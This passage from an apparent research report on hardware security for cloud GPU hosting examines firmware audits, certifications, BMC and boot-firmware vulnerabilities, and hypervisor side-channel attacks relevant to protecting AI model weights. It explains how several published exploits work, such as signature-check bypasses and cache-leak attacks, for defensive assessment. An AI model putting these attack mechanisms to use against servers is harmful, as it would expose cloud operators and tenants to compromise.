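| Core calls for managing virtual machines | Proved |
| Guest power management and various utility calls | Proved |
| Handling of memory faults and other aborts | Partly proved |
| Management of PCI devices | Still to come |
| Virtual interrupt controller | Still to come |
| Rust compiler and processor hardware | Assumed correct |

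Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine runs on all servers with Graviton5, AWS's newest Arm processor. The first of these, the M9g series, is for databases, analytics and similar work. AWS's GB200 racks use NVIDIA's Grace CPU, and AWS hasn't announced the engine for any GPU server. So for now, the proof doesn't apply to the AWS machines most likely to hold a large model's weights. Wilson's slides are misleading when they describe the engine's white paper as covering isolation "across all AWS workloads".

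A Graviton5 server with GPUs would solve only part of the problem, because something also has to set limits on which memory each GPU can reach. Setting those limits is presumably part of the PCI device management that Chong and colleagues list as future work.

The proof makes the usual assumptions for this kind of work, including that the processor doesn't leak data between virtual machines. If it did, the proof would still be valid, but tenants would be exposed. Mulligan says the results hold only if the team's model of the system is accurate. Someone also has to judge whether the specification defines the property customers care about, because Isabelle can't.

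Outsiders can't do much of this yet. AWS has released AutoCorrode, its toolkit for such proofs, as open source. PLDI's hands-on tutorial *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026) taught its engineers' work but was not a review of it. Saidi writes that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. Once it does, checking will take much less work than a normal audit, because reviewers can have Isabelle recheck all 330,000 lines and spend their own time on the specification and assumptions. They would still need evidence that AWS's servers run the code they had read.

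### Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA

Google has hired NCC Group several times, but the published reviews don't cover the Titan chip or the Titanium adapter. The closest is *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), which reviews a service that runs AI requests from people's phones on Google's TPUs. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. They spent 21 of those days on the architecture of the whole system, including a hardened TPU platform that Google connects to the "Titanium Intelligence Enclave". Most of the rest went on source code, cryptography and configuration, where the most notable problems they found were low-risk. The review left out the confidential computing platform that Google builds on AMD processors.

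Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users well against a malicious insider, but that Google as an organization could still get at their data. Their reasoning applies to every server in this comparison. A chip has to work on unencrypted data, so its designer can always add a hidden channel that copies the data out. Cryptographic methods can compute on data without revealing it, but today they can handle only simple tasks, and running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks. Customers who put weights on NVIDIA GPUs can't avoid trusting NVIDIA, whichever cloud owns the server.

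Two smaller reviews cover customers' data in Google's cloud. Visinescu, also of NCC Group, examined Confidential Mode for Hyperdisk. The disk's encryption key exists in readable form in two places, the key service's HSM and an AMD-protected enclave on the machine that accesses the storage. Google is less clear about where the keys for its standard disks are readable, although NCC Group lists the Hyperdisk project as only 10 person-days. For Confidential Space, which lets customers run sensitive work in isolation, the consultants mostly tested a live production environment, according to NCC Group's *Public Report*. Neither the AWS review nor the Hyperdisk review did this.

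Google has also acted as an outside reviewer. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* describes how Google's engineers reviewed the code of Intel's TDX module, which enforces confidential computing on Intel CPUs. They searched it by hand, with their own tools and with AI models. Intel fixed what they found and advised its customers. A neocloud that buys Intel servers benefits from that work without paying for it, as long as it installs the updates.

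Public reviews of Azure Boost or BlueField are hard to find, and Kelly doesn't cite one for Azure Boost in his talk on Azure's hardware. This is weak evidence that no reviews exist, since Microsoft and NVIDIA may share them with large customers under confidentiality agreements, but ordinary customers couldn't read or rely on those. The lack of public reviews matters most for BlueField, because much of the separation between tenants at neoclouds depends on it.

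### How a S.A.F.E. review works

Companies that buy servers usually can't read the firmware's source code, because manufacturers keep it private. Large customers used to commission their own audits, which was expensive for everyone and left small buyers without any. In October 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP) started the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme, in which an approved reviewer reads the code once and publishes a short result for all buyers. The first reviewers were Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group, and the first companies to take part were AMD, Intel and the memory maker SK hynix, according to EDACafe's *Open Compute Project Tackles Data Center Hardware and Firmware Security*.

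Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, explain the procedure from NCC Group's side. The manufacturer hands over design documents and schematics, and the reviewer writes or checks a threat model, which lists the attacks the device should withstand. The review then has up to three scopes, each of which builds on the one before:

| Scope | Question | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
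| 1 | Can an attacker compromise a component? | Reading source code for commands, communications and cryptography |
| 2 | Do the components trust each other too much? | Examining the boundaries between subsystems |
| 3 | Does the device resist physical attack? | Probing interfaces, disturbing the chip to cause faults, measuring leaked signals |

In one device it reviewed, NCC Group found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected area, which an attacker could have used to get from one to the other. In another, its consultants tried to make the main chip skip its firmware checks at boot by causing electrical or similar faults, and showed in a short time that such attacks were plausible.

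The manufacturer gets a detailed report, fixes what it chooses and can ask for a retest. Only a short-form report becomes public, on OCP's GitHub page, and only if the manufacturer requests it. Manufacturers can keep results they dislike private, so the public reports probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is. The reviewer can refuse to issue the short-form report if the manufacturer withheld too much information.

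S.A.F.E. has no pass mark. Kondziela and colleagues write that a review only gives assurance that someone examined the device using a common method. They add that a manufacturer can publish a report with unresolved problems. But the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* calls a device "approved" once the reviewer has submitted the report, and manufacturers use that word in their marketing. A buyer should read the report itself, especially its scope and list of open issues. One of SK hynix's first published reports, which IOActive (2026) links to as an example of its work, covers only threat modelling.

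### Which products have reports

Microsoft named a GPU (AMD's MI300X), an SK hynix solid-state drive and Caliptra, the open root-of-trust design, among the early audits. It has since published an audit report for its Integrated HSM. The reports most relevant to neoclouds may be those for AMI, whose firmware runs on many manufacturers' servers. In 2024 AMI completed audits of the Community Editions of Aptio (its boot firmware) and MegaRAC (its BMC firmware).

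An audit covers one version of one product's firmware. The Community Editions are AMI's open versions, and a server manufacturer may ship different firmware. AMI warns that checking copies of open firmware can become impossible when companies keep branching off their own versions. A neocloud that finds an AMI report on GitHub therefore can't assume it covers the Supermicro or Dell server in its racks. It has to compare the version in the report with the version on the machine.

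Repeat audits keep a report useful, and Microsoft has some power to require them because it signs other companies' startup code so that machines with secure boot will accept it. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, Microsoft allows at most 12 months between audits for code it signs this way. IOActive, which sells the audits, expects the code review for a follow-up version to take 75 to 90 percent less effort than the original.

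Hyperscalers also shape the programme in other ways. The Open Compute Project lists contacts from Google and Microsoft, and the reviewer ivision describes S.A.F.E. as a scheme for devices sold to hyperscalers. There is no clear public evidence that CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe or Nebius takes part or requires S.A.F.E. reports from its suppliers. Nebius bases racks on OCP designs, but using those designs doesn't commit a company to audits.

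A neocloud can benefit without joining, since the short reports are free to read. Like a hyperscaler, it could also write into its purchase contracts a requirement for a current report on the exact firmware it will receive, with scope 3 for parts that technicians handle. Whether a manufacturer agreed would depend on the size of the order. CoreWeave could probably insist, while a company buying a few hundred servers might have to take what is on offer.

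### Open firmware, standard modules and the Integrated HSM

Companies in OCP also share designs that an operator without its own chip team can use. The standard control module may be the most useful to a neocloud, because using the same audited card in every manufacturer's servers would leave one kind of management firmware to watch instead of one per supplier. OpenBMC, an open-source replacement for manufacturers' BMC firmware, would let the operator read the code and fix flaws without waiting for the manufacturer. But OpenBMC has flaws too, and the operator would need engineers who can maintain it.

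OCP's attestation work builds on SPDM, the protocol that CoreWeave lists among its checks. A shared format lets the same software query a network card from one company and a drive from another. To judge the responses, the operator still needs each supplier's expected fingerprints for each firmware version. Short S.A.F.E. reports can help if they identify the exact firmware that the reviewers examined.

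At an OCP summit in Europe, Microsoft announced that it would open much of the software for its Integrated HSM. The firmware is already public, and Microsoft plans to release the driver and the rest of the software. It also plans to start an OCP group to work on the architecture, protocols, firmware and hardware. Microsoft says this lets customers and regulators check the implementation themselves rather than rely on its assertions.

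That is partly right. Anyone can now look for bugs in the firmware, but to know that an Azure server runs it, a customer also needs to build the same file from the published code and match its fingerprint against the chip's attestation. Microsoft's list of planned releases doesn't include the chip's circuit design, whereas Caliptra's developers publish theirs, along with its tests and records of their coverage. Neither design helps a neocloud directly until it can buy a chip that uses the design.

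### What SOC 2 and ISO certificates cover

Clouds of every size advertise SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certifications. These are evidence of how a company runs itself, but they reveal little about its hardware. Customers still often treat them as proof of security, and many won't sign a contract without them.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security that requires a company to identify its risks, decide how to handle each one, and keep reviewing the results. NCC Group's own certificate, issued by LRQA, approves only the firm's "Management System" at a list of locations. An auditor could certify a cloud whose BMCs run old firmware, provided the company had recorded the risk and decided how to handle it.

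Strictly speaking, SOC 2 is an accountant's report rather than a certificate. It covers whether a company's controls meet published criteria for security and related subjects. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of months. The company describes its own controls, so the report's value depends on which ones it includes. If a neocloud lists "we erase local drives and check firmware before each new rental", the auditor will look at records from a sample of rentals. If it doesn't list that control, a clean report doesn't show whether firmware was altered. Even when the control is listed, the auditor checks that staff followed the procedure, not whether it would catch a skilled attacker.

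The same difference appears further up the supply chain. Supermicro lists "supplier ISO certifications", which concern how suppliers manage their work, next to X-ray checks of the motherboards themselves.

FIPS 140-3 is closer to what a buyer of security hardware might want, since an accredited laboratory tests the cryptographic module itself against fixed requirements. But it does not cover the server around the module. A validated HSM's certificate remains valid even if the HSM sits on a motherboard whose BMC any tenant can take over.

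## Laboratory findings and internet scans: management controllers and boot firmware

To find weaknesses that certificates don't cover, security researchers reverse-engineer firmware, attack servers in the laboratory and scan the internet for exposed controllers. Nearly all of their published findings concern parts that anyone can buy.

### How an attacker keeps a server through its BMC

*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), the slides from an August talk at the Black Hat security conference, explains why a compromised BMC is hard to clean. Reinstalling the server's operating system or replacing its disk doesn't help, because the BMC's firmware is on a separate flash chip. Updating that firmware should work, but the BMC itself installs the update and reports which version it now has. iLOBleed, malware reported on HPE servers in 2021, faked firmware updates and stayed in place.

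An attacker who controls the BMC can restart the server from a disk image of their choice and type at its console. Some BMCs also let the attacker reach the host's memory. In 2019, researchers did this on HPE and Dell servers without running any software on the host. On an ordinary GPU server, the whole model passes through that memory in plaintext as it loads. Moore found the host's memory harder to reach on Supermicro boards, where the attacker first has to change protection settings and restart the host, and where the host's IOMMU can still block the access.

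Bare-metal clouds also have to guard against attacks in the opposite direction, from the host to the BMC. Commands sent through KCS, the internal interface between the two, require no login, and Moore found that OpenBMC treats them all as an administrator's commands unless the server's owner has turned on a filter.

Many flaws in BMC security notices "require administrator access". That requirement is some reassurance to a company that runs its own servers, but very little on bare metal where KCS is open to tenants. Moore notes that bare-metal providers disable KCS for this reason, but he doesn't say how many do.

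### Supermicro's signature check

A BMC should reject firmware that its manufacturer hasn't signed, even if an administrator tries to install it. On Supermicro boards, researchers defeated this check three times in about a year.

A Supermicro BMC firmware file contains several regions, such as the bootloader and the Linux kernel, and a table that lists them. The BMC reads the table to find out which regions the signature covers, computes a fingerprint of those regions and compares it with the signature. Because the table came from the same file, an attacker could alter it so that the BMC checked genuine Supermicro code but installed something else.

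Researchers at NVIDIA found the first flaw. Binarly, a company that analyses firmware, then found ways around Supermicro's fixes. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, Binarly's account of the affair, gives this sequence:

| Made public | Flaw | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | The BMC didn't properly check the table in the uploaded file |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | A way around the fix for CVE-2024-10237 |
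| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | A similar flaw in a second checking method, on other Supermicro products |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | A way around the fix for CVE-2025-7937 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | A way around the fix for CVE-2025-6198 |

Supermicro's early fixes restricted where the table could sit and what it could list, but did not ensure that the signature covered the table the BMC had read. One fix removed the restrictions that an earlier one had added. The January 2026 firmware fixes this, and Ivanov, who tried to bypass this fix too, concludes that Supermicro has solved the problem.

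All of these attacks require the attacker to have administrator access to the BMC or to trick an administrator into installing a bad file. Because of that requirement, the public record for one of the January flaws, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2026), gives it a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. The record also includes a January 2026 assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which knew of no exploitation and rated the possible damage as total.

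The attack on the second checking method also worked on boards with a hardware root of trust switched on. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes a modified Linux kernel that ran at startup on such a board, and the BMC would also accept an older, vulnerable version of Supermicro's firmware. A neocloud that had bought and enabled the root-of-trust feature would still have had no protection against this attack.

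Ivanov still objects that Supermicro kept the same signing keys, which he thinks it should have replaced as a precaution. He also objects that, on the newer of the two boards he studied, the corrected check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, not in the protected environment that the old check used. An intruder who already has full control of the BMC could therefore probably switch the new check off. Ivanov studied only one board for each checking method, so a neocloud has to look up the corrected version for the boards in its own GPU servers.

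### AMI's login flaw

An attacker needs administrator access to exploit the Supermicro flaws. A flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI sells to server manufacturers, let anyone who could reach the BMC over the network bypass the login with a specially crafted web request. The security company Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025 as CVE-2024-54085, according to TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk*.

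On 25 June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Moore describes it as the first BMC flaw on that list. The listing is good evidence that the flaw was used in a real attack, but it doesn't name the victims, so we can't tell from it whether they included a GPU cloud. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* lists NVIDIA among the manufacturers whose servers have used MegaRAC.

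Here, too, an earlier repair hadn't ended the problem. Eclypsium found the new flaw by building on a similar login bypass it had published in July 2023, according to its report *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. In *Lights Out Forever*, its report on the 2023 flaws, the company warned that attackers could reach them over the network or from a compromised host, which is the access a hostile bare-metal tenant has.

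### BMCs that give away password clues

Administrators often reach BMCs through IPMI, a management protocol whose version 2.0 dates from 2004. During an IPMI 2.0 login, the BMC sends a value computed from the account's password before the client has proved that it knows the password. Anyone who receives this value can test password guesses against it on their own computer, without contacting the BMC again or triggering a lockout. Researchers published the weakness in 2013. The specification requires this behaviour, so there is no patch.

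The same design requires every BMC to store its passwords in recoverable form, because the BMC needs the original password to compute the value. Moore found that Supermicro encrypts the stored passwords with a key built into the firmware and identical across units. Anyone can extract the key from a public firmware file and use it to read any leaked password database.

On 6 May 2026 the Israeli security company Lava counted 36,872 internet addresses that answered IPMI requests. Of these, 24,650 returned password-derived values, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Lava could match more than 30 percent of these values to common passwords or predictable factory formats.

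Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that Lava recovered the factory passwords of two Supermicro boards at an unnamed American bare-metal GPU provider. Lava's researchers didn't log in, and the provider has since closed the exposure. The case shows that a GPU cloud can make this mistake with modern servers, but two boards at one company aren't enough to tell how many others have made it.

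### The runZero study

Moore's study was larger and more detailed. He aimed to find new flaws in BMC firmware and count how many devices have them.

For the first, he collected 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers, mostly by downloading them, and used software to unpack and decompile them. Large language models helped search the code for leads. The whole project used 38 billion tokens in a month, half of them on large-scale measurement and only 5 percent on unpacking and analysing firmware. Moore and his colleagues tried to disprove each lead, ran some of the firmware in emulators and tested a few attacks on nine physical servers. They confirmed 123 findings and rated nine of them critical and 14 high.

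The press reported "more than a dozen" new flaws, which is also fair, since many of the 123 are minor or need a valid login. More alarming are four chains of flaws, across three manufacturers' software, that let an attacker without a password become an administrator. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* describes some of the causes. Several BMCs mishandle the login handshake if a client skips or reorders its steps. Supermicro had added a hidden fixed password to stop BMCs from leaking password-derived values, but this gave attackers a way in.

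For the count, Moore's team used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to build a list of 170,869 addresses. Their scanner contacted each address on the ports that management devices normally use, sent a few harmless commands that need no login, and identified the device from its replies. Some 126,000 answered, but 22 percent of those were decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives the number of exposed BMCs as 86,000, of which 54 percent had at least one of the new flaws. Moore's own slides have slightly lower counts, of 83,659 in one place and 82,455 in another. He also had data from inside the networks of runZero's customers:

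| | Public internet | Inside customers' networks |
|---|---|---|
| Management devices that answered | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs among them | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Gave out a password-derived value | 23,288 | 61,817 |
| Open without a password through older flaws | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without a password, new flaws included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

Moore left the decoys in his totals, so the internet percentages are too low. Removing 22 percent of the total as decoys would raise the 22.9 percent in the last row to roughly 29 percent, about the same as inside companies. The gap in the row above would remain. Moore attributes it to survivor bias, presumably meaning that attackers or owners have already dealt with the weakest machines on the public internet. Network World's somewhat different percentages come from Moore's later talk at the DEF CON conference.

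Moore's and Lava's scans each found about 24,000 BMCs on the internet that give out password-derived values. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent scans would provide, because both used Shodan to find addresses.

In August, Network World described the flaws as largely unpatched. runZero withheld the technical details while manufacturers worked on fixes, but its *Lights Out BMC Research* lists affected products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI and others, as well as OpenBMC. In *Lights Out*, posted on runZero's blog on 15 September, todb (2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI code that let attackers bypass the login or raise an account's privileges.

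The OpenBMC findings affect both hyperscalers and neoclouds. Supermicro has moved its newest generation to OpenBMC, and NVIDIA also builds on it. Moore says that hyperscalers' machines run it too, and Eclypsium said the same in 2023. A neocloud that chose OpenBMC to be able to read and repair the code still has that advantage, but it should turn off IPMI, as Moore recommends for all BMCs. He also recommends disabling KCS and suggests replacing IPMI with the newer Redfish protocol. Redfish is probably an improvement, although AMI's exploited flaw was in its Redfish code.

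### What a scan can't show about neoclouds

Neither scan is enough to rank neoclouds against hyperscalers. BTW Media points out that Lava counted addresses at one moment, not data centres, servers or customers. An address often doesn't reveal who owns the machine. Moore's team could match only 2,758 of 87,735 controllers to their servers.

A well-run neocloud would also be missing from the scans, because its BMCs would sit on a closed management network. AWS's BMCs would be missing too. The scans detect only BMCs whose network was left open, often by accident. Many servers have a network port that the BMC shares with the host, and Moore explains that a BMC whose settings reset may request an address on whatever network it finds there. Network World reports that some of the exposed machines held about a million dollars' worth of GPUs behind a web login with no password. Some of those machines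 may belong to neoclouds, but universities and ordinary companies also own GPU servers.

The internal data may be more useful for judging neoclouds, although it comes from closed corporate networks. There, 47 percent of devices gave out a password-derived value and 29 percent were open without a password. Companies seem to maintain BMCs less carefully when they believe nobody can reach them. If the same is true at some neoclouds, an intruder who got onto the management network could take over a large share of the servers.

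Software that provisions bare-metal servers can also give users a path to the BMC. In July 2026 OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, an open-source program for deploying physical servers. A user with permission to deploy a server through Ironic could use it to send commands of their choosing to that server's BMC. Isolating the BMC's network would not prevent this, because Ironic needs access to the BMC to do its job. None of the four neoclouds is known to use Ironic, and CoreWeave wrote its own software, but any cloud that automates bare-metal rentals needs a program with similar access.

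### The network-boot flaw of October 2026

Most manufacturers build their boot firmware from EDK II, an open-source codebase that the TianoCore community maintains. The big firmware suppliers AMI, Insyde and Phoenix all use it. In October 2026, TianoCore published CVE-2026-97631, a 16-year-old flaw in EDK II with a severity of 9.5 out of 10. Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google found it.

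The flaw is in the firmware code that starts a server over the network (PXE boot). While waiting for the operating system to arrive, the firmware also accepts network error messages and copies them into a 504-byte buffer. It doesn't check their length properly, so an overlong message overwrites neighbouring memory. The simplest result is that the server fails to start. According to Infobae, an attacker who knows the exact firmware version may be able to run their own code at the CPU's highest privilege level.

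Secure boot doesn't prevent this, because the firmware that misbehaves is genuine and has already passed its check. For the same reason, chips such as Titan and Cerberus, which check stored firmware, wouldn't catch the attack by themselves. Measured boot is also vulnerable, because the attacker's code runs while the startup process still has access to the TPM. Infobae reports that the code can defeat the checks that should prove a machine's state to a remote party. A neocloud that relies on the TPM to approve servers between customers could therefore get a clean report from a compromised machine.

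The attacker's code runs once and disappears at the next restart unless it installs something more permanent. The attacker must already have access to the local network, and the message must arrive during a network boot. TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* cites Jesse Michael of Eclypsium, who says that the attacker has to guess specific memory addresses and so must tailor the attack to each model, version and configuration. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reported no known attacks in the wild and predicted that mainly states and large criminal groups would try to use the attack.

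Servers that start only from a disk are not at risk, as Root.cz's *Šestnáct let stará chyba v implementaci UEFI umožňuje spuštění kódu* notes, and operators who don't need network boot can turn it off. Bare-metal clouds often do need it. CoreWeave's servers use it at every start, which gives an attacker many more chances than on a company server reinstalled every few years. But CoreWeave's BlueField cards could drop an attacker's messages if their rules are strict enough during startup.

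Other designs seem to avoid the problem. The BlueField, a card that anyone can buy, emulates the boot disk for Lambda's Bare Metal Instances, and the Nitro Controller supplies the boot disk for AWS's virtualized servers. A server that starts this way doesn't need the vulnerable driver, as long as its firmware never falls back to network boot.

Hyperscalers may be exposed too. Project Mu, Microsoft's hardened version of EDK II, included the vulnerable component, according to Infobae and IlSoftware.it's *UEFI, falla nel PXE nascosta per 16 anni*. Azure's servers may not be affected, though, because Microsoft can leave the network-boot driver out of the firmware it builds for them.

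The fix became public before most manufacturers were ready. Matrosov and Holmes had agreed to keep the flaw secret until January 2027, but AMI published a correction in September, and anyone who read it could work out the flaw. TianoCore merged the fix on 15 October and published its advisory a week later, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*. AMI, Insyde, Phoenix and others have to add the fix to their own versions, server manufacturers have to test and release it for each model, and operators have to install it. It isn't clear which server manufacturers have finished. It could take months before most servers are secure, according to TechRadar. The repair is an ordinary firmware update and doesn't require revoking keys.

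Flaws had been found in the same code before. In 2024 the French security company Quarkslab published nine flaws in EDK II's network-boot software, known as PixieFail, after what it called a "cursory inspection", and confirmed the vulnerable code in Project Mu too, as SecurityWeek reported. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such disclosures, had to track each manufacturer's status separately. Several teams then began automated testing of the code but evidently missed the flaw that Matrosov and Holmes found.

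### Why custom hardware has so few published flaws

Supermicro, AMI, HPE and Dell have long lists of published BMC flaws. No comparable list exists for Nitro Cards, Titan chips or the Azure Boost card. This may be because AWS, Google and Microsoft build better hardware, or because outsiders can't examine it.

There are reasons to expect hyperscalers' hardware to be better. Manufacturers sell BMCs to thousands of customers, so they include web consoles, old protocols and compatibility modes, where Moore found many of his flaws. A hyperscaler controls both ends of the connection, so it can leave these out. On AWS servers, an attack like the ones on Supermicro's signature check would also have to get past a separate computer, the Nitro Controller. Hyperscalers' staff also look for flaws, and in 2021 Google's researchers reported an OpenBMC login bypass that had the maximum severity score of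 10.

But researchers have far more access to commodity servers than to Nitro Cards. Moore's method starts with firmware files, which server manufacturers publish because their customers have to install them. Binarly could compare each Supermicro fix with the previous version. Anyone can also buy a used server and attack it at home. AWS doesn't sell Nitro Cards or publish their firmware, and a tenant who attacked one in a rented server could reach only the side that faces the tenant.

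When Supermicro repairs a flaw, it has to tell its customers, or they won't update. AWS can repair every Nitro Card itself, so it has much less need to announce the flaw. Some repaired flaws in custom hardware may therefore never have become public.

The history of IPMI suggests that a lack of published flaws is weak evidence of security. Moore counts only one published flaw in the core protocol code between 2013 and his own study, although researchers could download the firmware throughout. He then found several within months. The boot-firmware flaw went unnoticed for 16 years in code that anyone could read. A lack of published flaws is even weaker evidence for firmware that outsiders have never seen.

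OpenBMC and Project Mu offer the closest thing to an outside test of hyperscaler firmware, because hyperscalers use or maintain them and outsiders can read their code. Researchers found serious flaws in both. But hyperscalers share this code with the rest of the industry, and the findings are weak evidence about a chip like Titan, which does far less than a BMC and has far less code that could contain flaws.

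BlueField falls in between. Researchers can buy the card, and Moore traced the steps from an anonymous network connection to control of the host for seven product lines, including the BlueField-3. NVIDIA also has its own researchers, two of whom presented 18 bugs in BMC firmware in 2023. But outside researchers have given BlueField much less attention than Supermicro's BMCs.

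## Experiments on hypervisors and confidential computing

Virtual machines keep tenants off the main board, but a tenant's safety then depends on the hypervisor. Nebius and Crusoe use Linux's KVM, and AWS and Google build their own versions. Since 2025, outside researchers have repeatedly attacked KVM, including on production servers at AWS and Google.

### Reading another customer's memory on Google Cloud

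*Rain*, by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, most of them at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes an attack they ran from virtual machines rented through ordinary AWS and Google accounts. The attack, L1TF Reloaded, combines two processor flaws that cloud companies thought they had under control. Both flaws arise because a CPU guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, the CPU discards the results, but the discarded work leaves data in the cache.

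L1TF, discovered in 2018, affects Intel CPUs up to the Coffee Lake generation. It lets a virtual machine read any data in the L1 cache, a small fast memory inside each CPU core, even if it belongs to someone else. The only complete fix on these chips is to turn off the hardware that translates virtual machines' memory addresses, which makes the virtual machines far too slow. Clouds instead empty the cache before a virtual machine runs and don't let two customers share a core at the same time. But a core can run two threads at once, so the hypervisor may be running on one thread while the attacker's virtual machine runs on the other. Linux's documentation called it "debatable" whether anyone could exploit this in practice.

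The hypervisor doesn't normally put anything valuable in the cache at that moment, so the researchers used a "half-Spectre gadget" to make it do so. This is code that checks whether a number supplied by the virtual machine is within the bounds of a list, then looks up that entry. The CPU may predict that the check will pass and fetch data from wherever the number points. Google searched KVM for such code in 2020 and removed what it found, but the researchers found another example in a function that any virtual machine can call. One of the attacker's two virtual CPUs makes the hypervisor load a chosen address, and the other reads the data from the shared cache. The rule against sharing cores helps the attacker because it puts both virtual CPUs on the same core.

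The team rented entire physical hosts, a C5 at AWS and an N1 at Google, so that only their own data was at risk. Both companies knew about the tests and confirmed that shared hosts run the same hardware and software. Neither gave the researchers inside information. The team tried to extract the private key of a web server in a second virtual machine.

| | Researchers' own server, standard KVM | Google Cloud N1 | AWS C5 |
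|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | About 1 byte per second | About 1 byte per second | About 1 byte per second |
| Bytes read correctly | About 95% | About 50% | About 95% |
| Data from the host | Yes | Yes | Yes, not sensitive |
| Data from the other virtual machine | Yes, the private key | Yes, the private key | None |

On Google Cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the whole key, in an average of 14.2 hours. The time varied because the first step, finding the gadget's data in physical memory, could take anywhere from half an hour to three days. Reading the key took less than half an hour. An undisclosed Google defence caused the higher error rate, but the attack could check each step and go back after a mistake. All ten attempts made while added virtual machines overloaded the cache, disks and network also succeeded.

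On AWS, the researchers could read the host's memory and detect two other virtual machines, but they couldn't read those machines' data. The Nitro Hypervisor removes customers' memory from its own address map, so the CPU can't be tricked into fetching it. This is the best outside evidence so far that Nitro's hypervisor resists an attack that works on standard KVM.

Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) write in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, their report to the companies, that some information about the other virtual machine was still readable through a different part of AWS's map. They didn't check whether customers' data remained in places such as input and output buffers, and AWS didn't tell them exactly what it removes. Reading the host's memory could also help an attacker exploit a different bug.

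Neither company detected the attacks over several months, although Google has monitored for some L1TF attacks since 2018. A cloud provider's statement that it has seen no such attacks is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

Saidi wrote in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data on Nitro "is not at risk" and that customers didn't need to do anything. But Google agreed that the attack directly threatened its customers and paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud bug programme had given. It also deployed Address Space Isolation on the affected CPUs, which keeps sensitive memory out of the hypervisor's map most of the time. A spokesperson told CyberScoop (*Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data*, 2025) that Google had applied new fixes. Amazon sponsored part of the research, and both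 companies gave the team free cloud credits.

At one byte per second, copying a terabyte of model weights would take more than 30,000 years, so an attacker would look for something small, such as the key to an encrypted weight file. Once the attacker had found a 32-byte key, reading it would take about half a minute, plus repeats to correct errors. The servers that hold today's GPUs have newer CPUs without this flaw. Older CPUs are more likely in a cloud's general-purpose machines, which a customer might use for storage or key management. Hertogh and colleagues estimated that 4 of AWS's 10 Intel general-purpose server types, and 4 of 20 at Google, might still use affected chips.

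### VMScape

VMScape, an attack from ETH Zurich, works on newer processors. It targets QEMU, the program that commonly runs beside KVM and imitates disks, network cards and other devices for a virtual machine. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, it affects every generation of AMD's Zen processors and older Intel CPUs.

A CPU's branch predictor uses the destinations of earlier jumps in a program to guess where the next one will go. On Zen chips, the predictor can't distinguish jumps in a virtual machine from jumps on the host. A malicious virtual machine can train the predictor so that, when QEMU next runs, the CPU briefly executes code of the attacker's choice and leaks QEMU's memory through the cache. On an AMD Zen 4 host with unmodified QEMU, the attack read 32 bytes per second and took 1,092 seconds, about 18 minutes, to find and copy a disk encryption key.

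QEMU normally runs as a separate process for each virtual machine, so the stolen key would usually protect the attacker's own disk. This makes VMScape less alarming for other customers than the attack on Google Cloud. Someone who has broken into an ordinary account inside a company's virtual machine can still use it to steal the key to the whole disk. It also exposes any credentials the operator has left in QEMU. On AWS, most of QEMU's usual work happens on the Nitro Cards, which this attack doesn't reach.

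Linux now clears the predictor after a virtual machine runs and before QEMU resumes. According to the abstract quoted by Semiconductor Engineering (2025), this has "minimal performance impact in common scenarios". Intel says in *VMSCAPE* (2025) that its existing mitigations can address the problem and that its engineers are working with Linux developers to apply them.

A cloud can apply the fix only if its staff know about it. The flaw became public in September 2025, but no one posted it to oss-security, the main public mailing list for such flaws, until a reader asked about it in mid-November. In *Re*, Solar Designer (2025) replied with the details and noted that news of CPU flaws usually reaches the list through notices from the Xen project. Xen wasn't affected, so the project hadn't issued one. CPU makers warn operating-system and hypervisor developers privately, which helps AWS, Google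 and Microsoft because they write their own hypervisors. A small neocloud might have only the public notices.

### Escapes in 2026

Both of these attacks read memory slowly. An escape is worse because the attacker can run code on the host. Researchers published several escapes in 2026 that affect software that neoclouds use.

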